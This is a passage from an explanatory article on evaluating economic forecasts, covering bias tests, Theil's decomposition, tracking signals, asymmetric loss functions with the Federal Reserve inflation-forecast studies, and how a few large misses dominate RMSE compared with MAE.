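The mean error can also have the opposite sign from most of the individual errors. In Coroneo's data for 2019–23, the median four-quarter-ahead error was −0.20, so at least half of the forecasts were too high, even though the average forecast was too low. The Bank describes an unbiased forecast as one that is as likely to be too low as too high. Strictly, that is a condition on the median error, but the Bank tests the mean.

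Finally, a nonzero mean error may reflect the forecaster's choice of what to report. The Bank's main forecasts give the single most likely outcome, the mode. If the risks are mostly of higher inflation, the mean lies above the mode, and even a perfectly judged mode will be too low on average. *Learning from forecast errors* says the gap is usually small, with some notable exceptions. Coroneo adds that central banks may deliberately forecast too high or too low if they consider errors in the other direction more harmful.

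### Biases that cancel over time

A mean error near zero can hide two opposite biases. According to Coroneo's figures, the mean error of the Bank's one-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts was −0.16 in 2014–18 and +0.14 in 2019–23. Over the whole decade, it was −0.01, which would suggest no bias. These are small biases at a short horizon, and chance may explain them.

The European Central Bank's (ECB) inflation projections are a clearer case. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024), in *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000*, examined projections of core inflation, which excludes energy and food. The projections were consistently too high from 2013 to the first half of 2021, and too low in the high-inflation period that followed. At four quarters ahead, the errors changed sign only three times in the whole sample, and at longer horizons only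 twice. The samples had 48 to 58 errors depending on the horizon, and 50 independent errors would change sign about 25 times. Overlap between forecasts reduces the expected number, but hardly to two or three. Even so, a standard test over the full sample found no bias.

The usual remedy is to test the errors in shorter, overlapping windows. Bank of England staff tested wage growth forecasts in 16-quarter windows and found significant overprediction before the pandemic and significant underprediction after it, in forecasts one and two years ahead. Testing many windows makes a false positive more likely, so both central banks use stricter thresholds than for a single test.

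The length of the window is a judgment call, and it can determine whether a test finds bias. For headline inflation, Chahad and colleagues found bias at almost every horizon with 32-quarter windows but at none with 40-quarter windows. Short windows contain too few errors for a reliable test, while in long ones opposite biases can cancel again.

### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

Biases in high forecasts can also cancel biases in low ones. Suppose inflation turns out to be 1%, 2% and 3% in three successive years. Forecaster E predicted 0%, 2% and 4%, and forecaster F predicted 2% every year. E's errors are +1, 0 and −1, and F's are −1, 0 and +1. Both forecasters have a mean error of zero and an RMSE of 0.82. But E correctly predicted that inflation would rise each year and overstated the size of the rises, while F predicted no change.

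The economists Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed a test in 1969 that picks up E's exaggeration. The evaluator fits a straight line to the outcomes y and the forecasts f:

y = a + bf + u

Here u is the difference between the outcome and the line. If the forecasts need no adjustment, a is 0 and b is 1, and the evaluator tests both conditions together. For E the fitted line is y = 1 + 0.5f, so halving each forecast and adding 1 would have removed every error. The mean error equals a + (b − 1) times the average forecast. For E the two terms cancel, because the average forecast is 2 and 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.

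The Bank's forecasts of economic growth showed a similar pattern. Excluding the pandemic quarters, the one-year-ahead forecasts had a mean error of only +0.1 points over 2015–25, but they failed the regression test with a p-value of 0.00 to two decimal places. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the forecasts needed no adjustment.) Most of the comparison models failed too, and the staff suggest that frequent revisions to the growth data may be partly responsible.

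The inflation forecasts passed the test at one year ahead (p = 0.55) and, more narrowly, at two years (p = 0.09), despite the surge, but failed at three years. Passing is weak evidence of good calibration here. The two-year forecasts passed even with a mean error of +1.6 points over the decade, because their errors were too scattered and too closely correlated for the test to reject them.

The regression also needs forecasts that vary, so it can't estimate a slope for forecaster F, who always said 2%. Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless*, point out that the Federal Reserve's median projections for inflation two and three years ahead are almost always about 2%, its target. Suppose such projections have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and outcomes scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 40 independent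 observations, the standard error of the slope is 1.5 / (0.1 × √40), or about 2.4, which is too large to distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 0.

A failed test doesn't show the direction of the errors either, because forecasts that were always too high would fail as readily as ones that were always too low. The evaluator has to look at a and b to see what went wrong. A regression over the full sample can also miss biases that cancel over time. The ECB's core inflation projections passed this test.

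### Theil's shares

The econometrician Henri Theil took the split of the MSE one step further, by dividing the scatter into two parts. Write s_f and s_y for the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes, and r for the correlation between them. The variance of the errors is then

s² = (s_f − s_y)² + 2(1 − r) × s_f × s_y

Dividing each part of the MSE by the total gives three shares that add up to 1:

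Bias share = m² / MSE

Variance share = (s_f − s_y)² / MSE

Covariance share = 2(1 − r) × s_f × s_y / MSE

The bias share is the last column of the Bank of England table above. The variance share is the fraction of the MSE that comes from forecasts varying more or less than the outcomes. The covariance share is the rest, which comes from imperfect correlation between forecasts and outcomes.

The variance share is easy to misread, because the forecasts with the lowest MSE should vary less than the outcomes. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.6 and outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, the best forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.6 and an MSE of 0.64. Their variance share is (1 − 0.6)² / 0.64 = 25%, which looks like a fault. The worse forecasts, with a standard deviation of 1 and an MSE of 0.80, have a variance share of zero.

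Theil also gave a second version that avoids this problem. It keeps the bias share but replaces the other two:

Regression share = (s_f − r × s_y)² / MSE

Disturbance share = (1 − r²) × s_y² / MSE

The regression share is zero when the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is 1, as it is for the best forecasts in the example. It is 20% for the worse ones, which rescaling would improve.

Neither version shows the direction of the bias, because the bias share squares m. A and B both have a bias share of 100%, as would a forecaster with ten errors of +0.01, whose bias hardly matters. The shares are useful only alongside the RMSE and the signed mean error.

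### Tracking signals

The methods so far look back over a completed record. Businesses that forecast demand every week or month often want a warning as soon as a bias appears, and for this they use a tracking signal:

Tracking signal = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / MAE

For forecaster A the signal rises by 1 with every forecast and reaches +10. For B it falls to −10. For C it depends on the order of the errors. If the signs alternate, it never goes above 1, but if the five positive errors come first, it climbs to 5 and then returns to zero. The user chooses a threshold and reviews the forecasting method if the signal goes beyond it.

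The main weakness is that the running total never forgets. The data in *Learning from forecast errors* give the errors for nine one-year-ahead inflation forecasts that the Bank made from November 2021 to November 2023:

+7.38, +5.05, +1.69, −2.82, −0.99, +0.58, −1.34, −0.75, −0.65

The RMSE is 3.2 and the mean error is +0.9. The tracking signal is 2.7 after four errors and 3.5 after all nine. The signal rose even though four of the last five forecasts were too high, because the later errors were small and reduced the MAE, its denominator, from 4.2 to 2.4. A user would miss the reversal and conclude that the forecasts were still too low.

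In 1964 Trigg proposed a version that gradually forgets. It replaces the sum and the MAE with two running averages:

Eₜ = βeₜ + (1 − β)Eₜ₋₁

Mₜ = β|eₜ| + (1 − β)Mₜ₋₁

The signal is Eₜ / Mₜ, which lies between −1 and +1. The constant β controls how quickly old errors lose influence. If both averages start at the first of the Bank's nine errors, a β of 0.1 gives a final signal of +0.77, which still indicates underprediction, while a β of 0.5 gives −0.77, which indicates overprediction. The second is closer to what was happening by the end of the series, but with a β that high, the signal also reacts to chance runs of two or three errors.

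### The root error

*Measuring forecasting performance* (Kourentzes, Trapero and Svetunkov, 2016) tries to capture both the size and direction of errors in one measure by taking the square root of each error instead of squaring it. The root of a positive error such as +4 is a real number, 2, while the root of a negative error such as −4 is an imaginary number, 2i. Since real and imaginary numbers add up separately, positive and negative errors can't cancel.

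The average of these roots is a complex number, which can be drawn as an arrow whose length reflects the size of the errors and whose angle reflects their direction. The angle is 0 degrees if all the errors are positive, 90 if all are negative, and 45 if the two sides balance. The team rescales the angle to a "bias coefficient" that runs from −1 (all errors negative) to +1 (all positive). Forecasters A, B and C score +1, −1 and 0.

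One of their example sets has the errors −10, 2, 2, 3 and 3, with a mean error of zero. The square roots of the positive errors add up to 6.29 and the square root of −10 is 3.16i, so the angle is about 27 degrees and the bias coefficient is +0.41. The coefficient fairly describes a forecaster who is usually a little too low. But adding a constant to this forecaster's predictions would raise the RMSE, so the coefficient isn't a guide to corrections under squared error. The team notes that its "bias" differs from the bias in the mean error.

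The length of the arrow also depends on more than the size of the errors. It is 1 for A and B but 0.71 for C, although all their errors are equally large. The bias coefficient may still be useful for comparing products or companies, since it has no units. For a single inflation series, the RMSE and the mean error together are easier to interpret.

### Would more measures lead to better decisions?

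All these methods supplement the RMSE, and a 1992 exchange in the *International Journal of Forecasting* was about whether such additions are worthwhile. Armstrong and Collopy had compared error measures to find the best ones for choosing between forecasting methods. Winkler, a decision scientist, and Murphy, a meteorologist, objected to the search for a best measure. They argued that evaluators should start with the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which is how often each combination of the two occurs.

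They recommended looking at this distribution in two ways. The first is to take all the occasions with a given forecast, such as 4% inflation, and see what followed, which shows whether the forecasts are well calibrated. The second is to take all the occasions with a given outcome and see what had been forecast, which shows whether the forecaster could tell high-inflation years from low ones. Both require more than the errors. Forecasters E and F have the same three errors in a different order, so their RMSE, MAE, mean error and error distribution are identical. One can see that E knew far more than F only by pairing the forecasts with the outcomes. For the same reason, Winkler and Murphy saw little benefit in reporting several overall accuracy measures side by side.

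In their 1992 reply, *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures*, Armstrong and Collopy said that a richer set of measures would "probably not" improve the choice of forecasting methods. They had made about 500 test runs over three years, with six error measures and several thousand summary statistics, and doubted that more detail would have led them to better decisions. They cited a 1966 experiment in which people predicted less accurately after receiving information on a second, less important variable. They also warned that people with many measures to choose from may pick the ones that support what they already believe, as had happened in the debate over an earlier forecasting competition.

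Armstrong and Collopy called the matter an empirical question, but their only evidence on it was one laboratory experiment and their own experience. Their objection is strongest for the task they had in mind, comparing many methods across hundreds of series. A central bank that wants to know why its inflation forecasts went wrong has one series and a few dozen errors, and can easily plot every forecast against its outcome. Selective reporting is a danger in both settings. Armstrong and Collopy said researchers should choose their measures in advance and justify them, which was evidently not the custom. Ahlburg, another contributor to the exchange, had checked 17 papers on population forecasts and found that none justified its choice of error measure.

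## When missing high and missing low have different costs

One way to justify an error measure is to show that it reflects what the errors cost. The RMSE can do this only if the costs are symmetric, meaning that an overprediction costs the same as an underprediction of equal size:

L(e) = L(−e)

Squared error and absolute error both treat a forecast that is too high the same as one that is too low by the same amount, but in many real situations one is worse than the other. A hospital that runs out of blood is in far more trouble than one that has to throw some away.

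Suppose someone who acts on inflation forecasts loses $4 for each point of underprediction and $1 for each point of overprediction. Forecaster A, who was always 1 point too low, costs this user $4 per forecast, while forecaster B, who was always 1 point too high, costs $1. C, who made each of these errors half the time, costs $2.50 on average, and D, who made nine small errors and one large underprediction, costs $2.25. A, B and C tie on RMSE and D comes last, but this user should prefer B, then D, then C, then A.

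### Costs in proportion to the error

The costs in this example follow a piecewise linear loss function, which consists of two straight lines that meet at zero:

L(e) = a × e if the forecast was too low (e > 0)

L(e) = b × |e| if the forecast was too high (e < 0)

Here a is the cost per unit of underprediction and b the cost per unit of overprediction. A user can work out the average cost of a forecaster's record from two common statistics, the MAE and the mean error. Half their sum is the average underprediction (counting overpredictions as zero), and half their difference is the average overprediction:

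Average cost = a × (MAE + mean error) / 2 + b × (MAE − mean error) / 2

The formula doesn't use the RMSE. For D, which has an MAE of 0.75 and a mean error of +0.25, it gives 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25 = 2.25.

The best forecast follows from the same argument that gave the median under absolute error. Raising f by a small amount d now changes the expected cost by

d × [b × P(Y < f) − a × P(Y > f)]

The lowest point is where the bracket equals zero. For a continuous outcome, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the condition becomes

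P(Y < f) = a / (a + b)

When the cost of a miss is proportional to its size, the best forecast is a quantile, a value that the outcome has a given probability of falling below. If forecasting too low costs as much per unit as forecasting too high, that quantile is the median, as with absolute error. If forecasting too low costs four times as much per unit, it is the 80th percentile.

Suppose a shop forecasts daily demand and orders exactly that many units. Demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100. Each unit short costs the shop $4 in lost profit, and each unit left over costs $1. The shop should therefore order the 80th percentile of demand, which is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, or 1,084 units.

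| Forecast and order | RMSE | Expected units short | Expected units left over | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (mean) | 100 | 40 | 40 | $199 |
| 1,084 (80th percentile) | 131 | 11 | 95 | $140 |

Forecasting the 80th percentile instead of the mean raises the RMSE by 31%, because it adds a deliberate bias of 84 units to the same scatter (√(100² + 84²) = 131), but it lowers the expected cost by 30%. A manager who chose by RMSE would pick the mean, which costs $59 a day more. Choosing by MAE would lead to the same mistake, since the MAE is 80 for the mean and 106 for the 80th percentile.

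This matters more when the costs are more unequal. If forecasting a unit too low costs twice as much as forecasting a unit too high, the best forecast is the 67th percentile, which has an RMSE 9% higher than the mean forecast and an expected cost 9% lower. If it costs nine times as much, the best forecast is the 90th percentile, which has an RMSE 63% higher than the mean forecast and an expected cost 56% lower.

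### Costs that rise faster than the error

Piecewise linear loss charges the same for the hundredth missing unit as for the first. Often the later ones are worse. The linear-exponential loss function, which Varian proposed in 1974, allows for this in one direction:

L(e) = [exp(ke) − ke − 1] / k²

If k is positive, the loss from an underprediction grows exponentially with its size, while the loss from a large overprediction grows roughly linearly. With k = 1, missing low by 1 point produces about twice the loss of missing high by 1 point (0.72 compared with 0.37). At 3 points, it produces about eight times the loss (16.1 compared with 2.0). A negative k reverses this pattern. As k approaches zero, the loss approaches e²/2, which is symmetric and ranks forecasts exactly as squared error does.

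The best forecast has a simple formula if the outcome is normal. Writing e as Y − f, the expected loss is

{exp(−kf) × E[exp(kY)] − k(μ − f) − 1} / k²

where μ is the conditional mean. Setting its derivative with respect to f to zero gives

exp(kf) = E[exp(kY)]

For a normal outcome with variance σ², the right-hand side is exp(kμ + k²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by k leaves

f = μ + kσ²/2

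So the forecaster should report the mean plus a margin that depends on the costs and the uncertainty. With k = 1 and a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin is half a point.

The asymmetric quadratic loss function stays closer to the RMSE. It squares every error but gives the two directions different weights:

L(e) = p × e² if the forecast was too low

L(e) = (1 − p) × e² if the forecast was too high

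The weight p lies between 0 and 1, and p = 0.5 is ordinary squared error. Underpredictions are penalized p / (1 − p) times as heavily as overpredictions of the same size, so p = 0.8 penalizes them four times as heavily. The best forecast is where p times the average underprediction equals (1 − p) times the average overprediction. For a normal outcome with p = 0.8, the best forecast is 0.55 standard deviations above the mean. Piecewise linear loss with the same penalty ratio gives a larger margin, 0.84, because it puts less weight on the large overpredictions that a bigger margin causes.

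Under all three loss functions, the best forecast moves further from the mean as the outcome becomes less certain, though not at the same rate. If the standard deviation of a normal outcome doubles, the best forecast's distance from the mean doubles under piecewise linear and asymmetric quadratic loss, but quadruples under linear-exponential loss.

### The Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts

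If a forecaster may bias forecasts on purpose, a nonzero mean error could reveal which errors the forecaster most wants to avoid. Capistrán Carmona (2005), in *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts*, applied this idea to the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), whose staff prepare forecasts before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates. The Fed publishes these forecasts about five years later. Capistrán Carmona used quarterly forecasts of the output deflator, a measure of prices across the whole economy. They were made from November 1965 to May 1998 and looked up to four quarters ahead. He compared them with both early and fully revised inflation figures.

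The errors changed direction at about the time Paul Volcker, whose Fed fought inflation much harder than its predecessors had, became chairman in August 1979. From then until 1998, the staff's forecasts for one to four quarters ahead were too high by an average of about half a point compared with early figures, and 0.6 to 0.8 points compared with revised ones. Before Volcker, the forecasts were mostly too low, but the size of that bias is much less certain. Before 1975, one-quarter-ahead forecasts were too low by an average of 0.7 points compared with early figures and 1.7 compared with revised ones. From 1975 to 1979, forecasts for the nearest quarters showed no clear bias.

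An earlier study had missed this pattern. In *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, Romer and Romer (2000) regressed outcomes on staff forecasts from 1965 to 1991 and, by Capistrán Carmona's account, found the forecasts unbiased. Their sample contained over a decade of underprediction followed by over a decade of overprediction, and the two nearly canceled. When the economist Christopher Sims extended the data to 1995, he found some evidence of overprediction, because the added years gave it more weight in the sample.

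To estimate the costs behind the bias, Capistrán Carmona used a method developed by Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann. It assumes that the staff had an asymmetric quadratic loss function and made the best possible forecasts under it, and then looks for the value of p that would make the observed bias optimal. In its simplest form, the balance between average underpredictions and average overpredictions gives

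p = ½ × (1 − mean error / MAE)

A mean error of zero gives p = 0.5, or equal costs. Overprediction makes the mean error negative and raises p.

For the Volcker period and after, Capistrán Carmona combined the four horizons and estimated p at 0.80, which makes underpredictions four times as costly as overpredictions. The standard error was 0.05, so the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.70 to 0.90, which corresponds to cost ratios from about 2 to 9. For the earlier period, p was 0.25, which makes underpredictions one-third as costly as overpredictions. That estimate uses only 41 quarters and two horizons, and its confidence interval includes ratios from almost zero to nearly nine-tenths. He warned that estimates from so few observations are likely to be severely biased.

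He published the journal version, *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts* (2008), under the shorter name Capistrán. It has the same reversal in direction, but its abstract is more cautious. The forecasts "seem to have" underpredicted inflation before Volcker, and the results "suggest" that afterward inflation above the Fed's implicit target was costlier than inflation below it. The abstract gives no cost ratios, so the figures of one-third and four come from the 2005 version.

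Capistrán Carmona explains the later bias as caution. Suppose a central bank sets interest rates so that its inflation forecast equals its target. If it fears inflation above the target more than inflation below it, its forecast will include a safety margin above the inflation it actually expects. Bringing that forecast down to the target requires higher interest rates, so inflation will be below the target on average. Capistrán Carmona therefore suggests reading a 3.0% staff forecast from this period as a true Fed expectation of 2.5%.

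Some of his supporting evidence conflicts with the estimate. He quotes Alan Blinder, a vice-chairman of the Fed in the mid-1990s, who wrote that a central bank takes "far more political heat" for tightening early against inflation than for easing early against unemployment. By that account, the Fed faced more political danger from overpredicting inflation and raising rates needlessly, whereas the estimate for the same years implies that underprediction was worse.

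### Do biased forecasts reveal costs?

The formula for p turns almost any bias into a cost ratio, whatever caused it. Forecaster D has a mean error of +0.25 and an MAE of 0.75, so p is one-third and underpredictions seem half as costly as overpredictions. But the positive mean error comes entirely from one miss of +3. Without that miss, p would be 0.56 and underpredictions would seem 1.25 times as costly as overpredictions, even though D's actual costs would be the same.

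Capistrán Carmona therefore tested more than the average error. If the staff were making the best forecasts under a fixed loss function, information they had at the time shouldn't help predict their errors, once those errors are adjusted for the unequal costs. He tried to predict the adjusted errors from past errors, private forecasts and disagreement among private forecasters. The staff's forecasts passed in both periods. This is better evidence than the bias alone, but a pass can also mean the test was too weak. In his simulation with 100 observations, the test failed to detect some irrational forecasts when the costs were very unequal, and his main sample was smaller, at 76 quarters. He argues that using several kinds of information reduces the problem.

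A rival explanation is slow learning. Capistrán Carmona rejects it because the bias lasted for almost twenty years. In his example, a forecaster who starts with too high an estimate of average inflation corrects it as data come in, and the bias disappears. But this assumes that the average stays still. Suppose instead that it falls by d every quarter, and that the forecaster corrects the estimate by a fraction g of each new error. The error then settles at

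e = −d / g

If the average falls by 0.05 points per quarter and the forecaster corrects for a tenth of each error, the forecasts will be half a point too high for as long as the decline continues. Much of the large fall in US inflation between 1979 and 1998 came in the first few years, so learning may explain the early overprediction better than the later overprediction.

Economists have also suggested that the staff may have misjudged how low unemployment could go before inflation began to rise. Estimates of that rate appear to have been too low in the 1960s and 1970s and too high in the 1990s, which would have led the staff to underpredict inflation in the earlier period and overpredict it in the later one. Capistrán Carmona accepts that this may explain some of the bias but argues that the staff could have removed the rest by looking at their own past errors.

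The staff were well informed. In their 1996 working paper, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, Romer and Romer found that someone with both the Fed's forecast and a private one should have put almost no weight on the private one. Such forecasters seem unlikely to have overlooked a half-point bias for years. But their advantage after 1979 was smaller than this finding suggests. Capistrán Carmona found that the best combined forecast of current-quarter inflation gave about equal weight to the staff and a survey of private forecasters. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, found that private forecasts of consumer price inflation before the pandemic were about as good on average as the staff's.

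Private forecasters' errors also changed direction. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Disagreement and Biases in Inflation Expectations*, studied 62 regular participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2004. Between 31 and 37 of them had a statistically significant bias in their one-quarter-ahead forecasts, depending on whether the forecasts were compared with early or revised inflation figures. Many went from underpredicting inflation before about 1982 to overpredicting it afterward.

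Unequal costs alone can't produce that switch if each forecaster's costs stay the same. Under linear-exponential loss, the expected error is −kσ²/2. The variance σ² can rise or fall but is never negative, so the bias can change in size but not in direction. Capistrán and Timmermann had to add a constant c:

Expected error = c − kσ²/2

For example, suppose k is −1, so that overpredictions cost more, and c is −0.5, a constant tendency to predict too high. When the variance is 2, the expected error is +0.5, an underprediction. When the variance falls to 0.4, the expected error is −0.3, an overprediction. Inflation did become less volatile after 1982, so the model fits the switch. But the costs of errors don't explain the constant, which would be zero if the forecasters were rational. Including the constant also weakens the evidence for unequal costs. When Capistrán and Timmermann measured errors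 against revised data, 33 of the 62 forecasters appeared to have unequal costs without the constant, and only 17 did with it.

The timing also fits poorly with the explanation of the Fed's bias. Volcker's appointment may have changed what the Fed cared about, but it had no obvious effect on the consequences of errors for private forecasters. An unexpectedly large fall in inflation would explain why both groups started to overpredict within a few years of each other.

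In *Asymmetry, Complementarities, and State Dependence in Federal Reserve Forecasts*, Caunedo, DiCecio and colleagues (2020) examined the staff's one-quarter-ahead forecasts from 1967 to 2011. They allowed the relative seriousness of overprediction and underprediction to change in October 1979 and January 1984. Like Capistrán, they found that underpredicting inflation was the less serious error before Volcker. From 1984 onward, they found that the forecasts implied the two errors were equally serious. They attribute the overprediction in other studies mostly to the years in between, when inflation was falling consistently. This is hard to reconcile fully with Capistrán's results, which still showed overprediction in the early 1990s. The later study has 13 more years of data, and errors in the opposite direction during those years may have canceled the earlier ones.

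Caunedo and colleagues also let the harm from one error depend on others. For example, underpredicting inflation may do more harm if unemployment is also higher than expected. The staff's unemployment forecasts, judged alone, implied that underprediction was worse than overprediction, but when judged together with the forecasts of inflation and output, they implied that the two were almost equally bad. So the estimated harm of underprediction relative to overprediction depends partly on what else the economist includes in the loss function.

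Even if economists knew that a forecaster was rational and knew exactly what the forecaster believed, they couldn't always infer the forecaster's costs from the forecasts. Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, show that very different costs can lead to the same forecast. For a positive quantity with outcome y and forecast f, the median is the best forecast if the cost is the absolute error, |y − f|. It is also the best forecast if the cost is |y³ − f³| or |√y − √f|, because cubing positive numbers or taking their square roots doesn't change their order. If the outcome is 1, the cubic cost is 7 for a forecast of 2 and only 1 for a forecast of 0, so overprediction is much worse. The square-root cost is 0.41 for a forecast of 2 and 1 for a forecast of 0, so underprediction is worse.

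Lieli and colleagues show that loss functions lopsided in either direction could explain the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of French budget deficits from 1980 to 2000. To choose between them, an economist has to assume something about the costs, usually that they depend only on the error and not on the level of the outcome. Capistrán's loss function relies on this assumption, which is questionable for inflation because a central bank may worry more about inflation of 0% after a forecast of 1% than about inflation of 5% after a forecast of 6%.

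The evidence that the direction of the Fed's errors changed around 1979 is fairly strong, but the evidence that underpredictions were four times as costly afterward is weak. Better evidence would have to come from outside the forecasts, for example from records of how the staff chose their numbers.

### Why a forecaster might still report the mean

Unequal costs don't always make squared error the wrong choice. The shop in the earlier example was both forecaster and user, but a central bank's forecast has many users, and their costs may conflict. Suppose a union and an employer base a wage deal on the same inflation forecast. The union loses more if the forecast is too low, and the employer loses more if it is too high. If an error in the worse direction costs each side four times as much as an equal error in the other, the union wants the 80th percentile of the inflation distribution and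 the employer wants the 20th. If inflation is normally distributed with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 1 point, these are 3.8% and 2.2%.

A published forecast of 3.8% would suit the union, but the employer would have to know the size of the safety margin to remove it. If the forecaster publishes the mean, both sides can adjust it for their own costs when they decide what to do. Squared error is then a reasonable way to judge the published number, because the mean has the lowest expected squared error.

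But this works only if users also know the spread of possible outcomes. The shop can turn a mean forecast of 1,000 into the right order by adding 0.84 standard deviations. If it wrongly believes the standard deviation is 50 instead of 100, it orders 1,042 units, and its expected cost is $154 a day instead of $140. If it doesn't know the spread and orders the mean, its expected cost is $199 a day.

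The RMSE of unbiased past forecasts can serve as an estimate of the spread of future errors, but only while conditions stay the same. If a miss in one direction does four times as much harm as an equal miss in the other, the RMSE-based margin for adjusting the Bank of England's one-year inflation forecasts would have been 0.5 percentage points in 2015–19 and 3.1 points in 2022–25.

Even an accurate standard deviation isn't enough if the outcomes are skewed. In the earlier example, inflation was equally likely to be 1%, 2% or 6%. The mean is 3% and the standard deviation is 2.2 points, so the rule for normal outcomes gives a forecast of 4.8%. For a user who loses $4 per point of underprediction and $1 per point of overprediction, the expected cost is $3.79. A forecast of 6% would cost only $3.00, but the user can't work that out from the mean and standard deviation. As Capistrán Carmona notes,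 a forecaster who serves users with different loss functions needs to give them the whole distribution.

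## How a few large misses come to dominate

Overpredictions and underpredictions of the same size add equally to squared error, but large misses add disproportionately more than small ones. One miss of 3 points adds as much as nine misses of 1 point, or 36 misses of half a point. This is why forecaster D, who was closer than C in nine quarters out of ten, has the higher RMSE.

D's squared errors add up to 11.25, and the one miss of +3 accounts for 9 of that, or 80%. It accounts for only 40% of the total absolute error (3 out of 7.5). Even if D had been exactly right in the other nine quarters, the RMSE would have fallen only from 1.06 to 0.95. Reducing the large miss from 3 points to 2.5 would have helped more, bringing the RMSE down to 0.92.

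C's squared errors add up to 10. D's nine small errors add up to 2.25 when squared, so D would have ranked above C if the square of its large miss had been below 7.75, which means a miss of less than about 2.78 points. The ranking over ten quarters depends on about 0.22 points in one of them. For a series like GDP growth, a routine revision to one quarter's figure could reverse the ranking. Under the MAE, D ranks above C unless the large miss exceeds 5.5 points.

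A longer record dilutes a large miss, but slowly. If one of n errors is k times as large as each of the others, its share of the squared total is

k² / (k² + n − 1)

D's miss is six times the size of each of the other errors. One miss of that size makes up 80% of the total squared error in a record of ten forecasts, 48% in a record of 40 and 27% in a record of 100.

In the Bank of England's nine one-year-ahead inflation forecasts from November 2021 to November 2023, the first two errors, +7.38 and +5.05, make up 84% of the sum of squared errors and 58% of the sum of absolute errors. The RMSE is 3.2 for all nine forecasts and 1.5 for the last seven.

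### The ratio of RMSE to MAE

The gap between the RMSE and the MAE depends on how unequal the errors are in size. Brassington (2017), in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, gives the exact relationship:

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

A variance is never negative, so the RMSE can't be smaller than the MAE. There is also an upper limit. If we square the sum of the absolute errors, we get all the squared errors plus a set of cross-products, none of which is negative. The sum of squared errors therefore can't exceed the square of the summed absolute errors, and dividing by n and taking the root gives the second half of

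MAE ≤ RMSE ≤ √n × MAE

The RMSE reaches the upper limit when one forecast is wrong and all the others are perfect. The MSE is the sum of MAE² and the variance of the absolute errors. For D, both are 0.5625, so half of D's MSE comes from differences in the size of the errors.

| Errors | RMSE divided by MAE |
|---|---|
| All the same size | 1.00 |
| Normal distribution | 1.25 |
| Laplace distribution | 1.41 |
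| Forecaster D | 1.41 |
| Nine perfect forecasts and one miss | 3.16 |

When the ratio of RMSE to mean absolute error is well above 1.25, a few errors may dominate the RMSE. *Root mean square error or mean absolute error?* (2022) recommends using this ratio to tell whether errors come from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large errors are more common than under the normal distribution.

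In a short record, however, the ratio varies by chance. For ten independent normal errors, it typically varies by about 0.1, so D's 1.41 is weak evidence of heavy tails. For 40 errors, it typically varies by about 0.05, and a ratio of 1.41 would be hard to explain by chance.

A high ratio also doesn't show whether the large errors were isolated or clustered. Suppose a forecaster's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points for half of them and 3.7 for the other half, like the Bank's one-year-ahead RMSEs before and after the inflation surge. The ratio is then about 1.5, although neither period contains errors that are unusually large for that period. A plot of the errors over time would show the clustering.

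### Heavy tails and noisy scores

Heavy tails also make the RMSE less reliable as an estimate of how accurate a forecaster will be in future. The usual measure of heavy tails is the kurtosis, K. For errors that average zero, it is

K = E[e⁴] / (E[e²])²

The kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and 6 for a Laplace distribution. Since the MSE is an average of squared errors, its precision depends on how much the squared errors vary. Their variance is

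E[e⁴] − (E[e²])² = (K − 1) × (E[e²])²

Averaging n independent errors divides this variance by n. Taking the root and dividing by E[e²] gives the standard error of the MSE as a fraction of its true value:

Relative standard error = √[(K − 1) / n]

With 40 forecasts, the relative standard error of the MSE is 22% for normal errors and 45% for errors with a kurtosis of 9. The relative standard error of the RMSE is roughly half as large, or 11% and 22%. To measure the MSE as precisely with a kurtosis of 9 as with normal errors, an evaluator would need 160 forecasts instead of 40. For a quarterly series, that means 40 years of data instead of ten. If the errors are correlated, as they are when forecast periods overlap, the evaluator would need even more.

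The kurtosis is hard to estimate. A sample of n errors can't have a kurtosis above n, so an estimate from ten forecasts would always be too low if the true value were 20. D's ten errors have a kurtosis of 6.4, almost entirely because of one quarter's error.

To see what this noise does to a comparison, suppose that D has a one-in-ten chance each quarter of missing by 3 points, and otherwise misses by 0.5. D's skill never changes, but the results over ten quarters vary widely:

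| Large misses in ten quarters | Probability | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One | 39% | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| Two | 19% | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Three or more | 7% | 1.70 or more | 1.25 or more |

C's RMSE is always 1. D's RMSE would be half that in about a third of such records and higher than C's in the rest.

The MAE also varies from sample to sample, sometimes more than the RMSE relative to its size. Brassington prefers the MAE partly because it varies less in absolute terms, but it is also a smaller number. As a percentage of the true values, the standard errors for 40 normal errors are 11% for the RMSE and 12% for the MAE. For 40 Laplace errors, they are 18% for the RMSE and 16% for the MAE.

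Statisticians knew about this problem a century ago. Hodson recounts that when Ronald Fisher showed in 1920 that squared errors were best for normal data, he let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote. Eddington reported that absolute errors often worked better in practice, because real observations usually include some outliers. If just one error in 500 comes from a normal distribution three times as wide as the rest, the RMSE loses its small advantage in precision over absolute errors.

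### Forecasts with and without the pandemic

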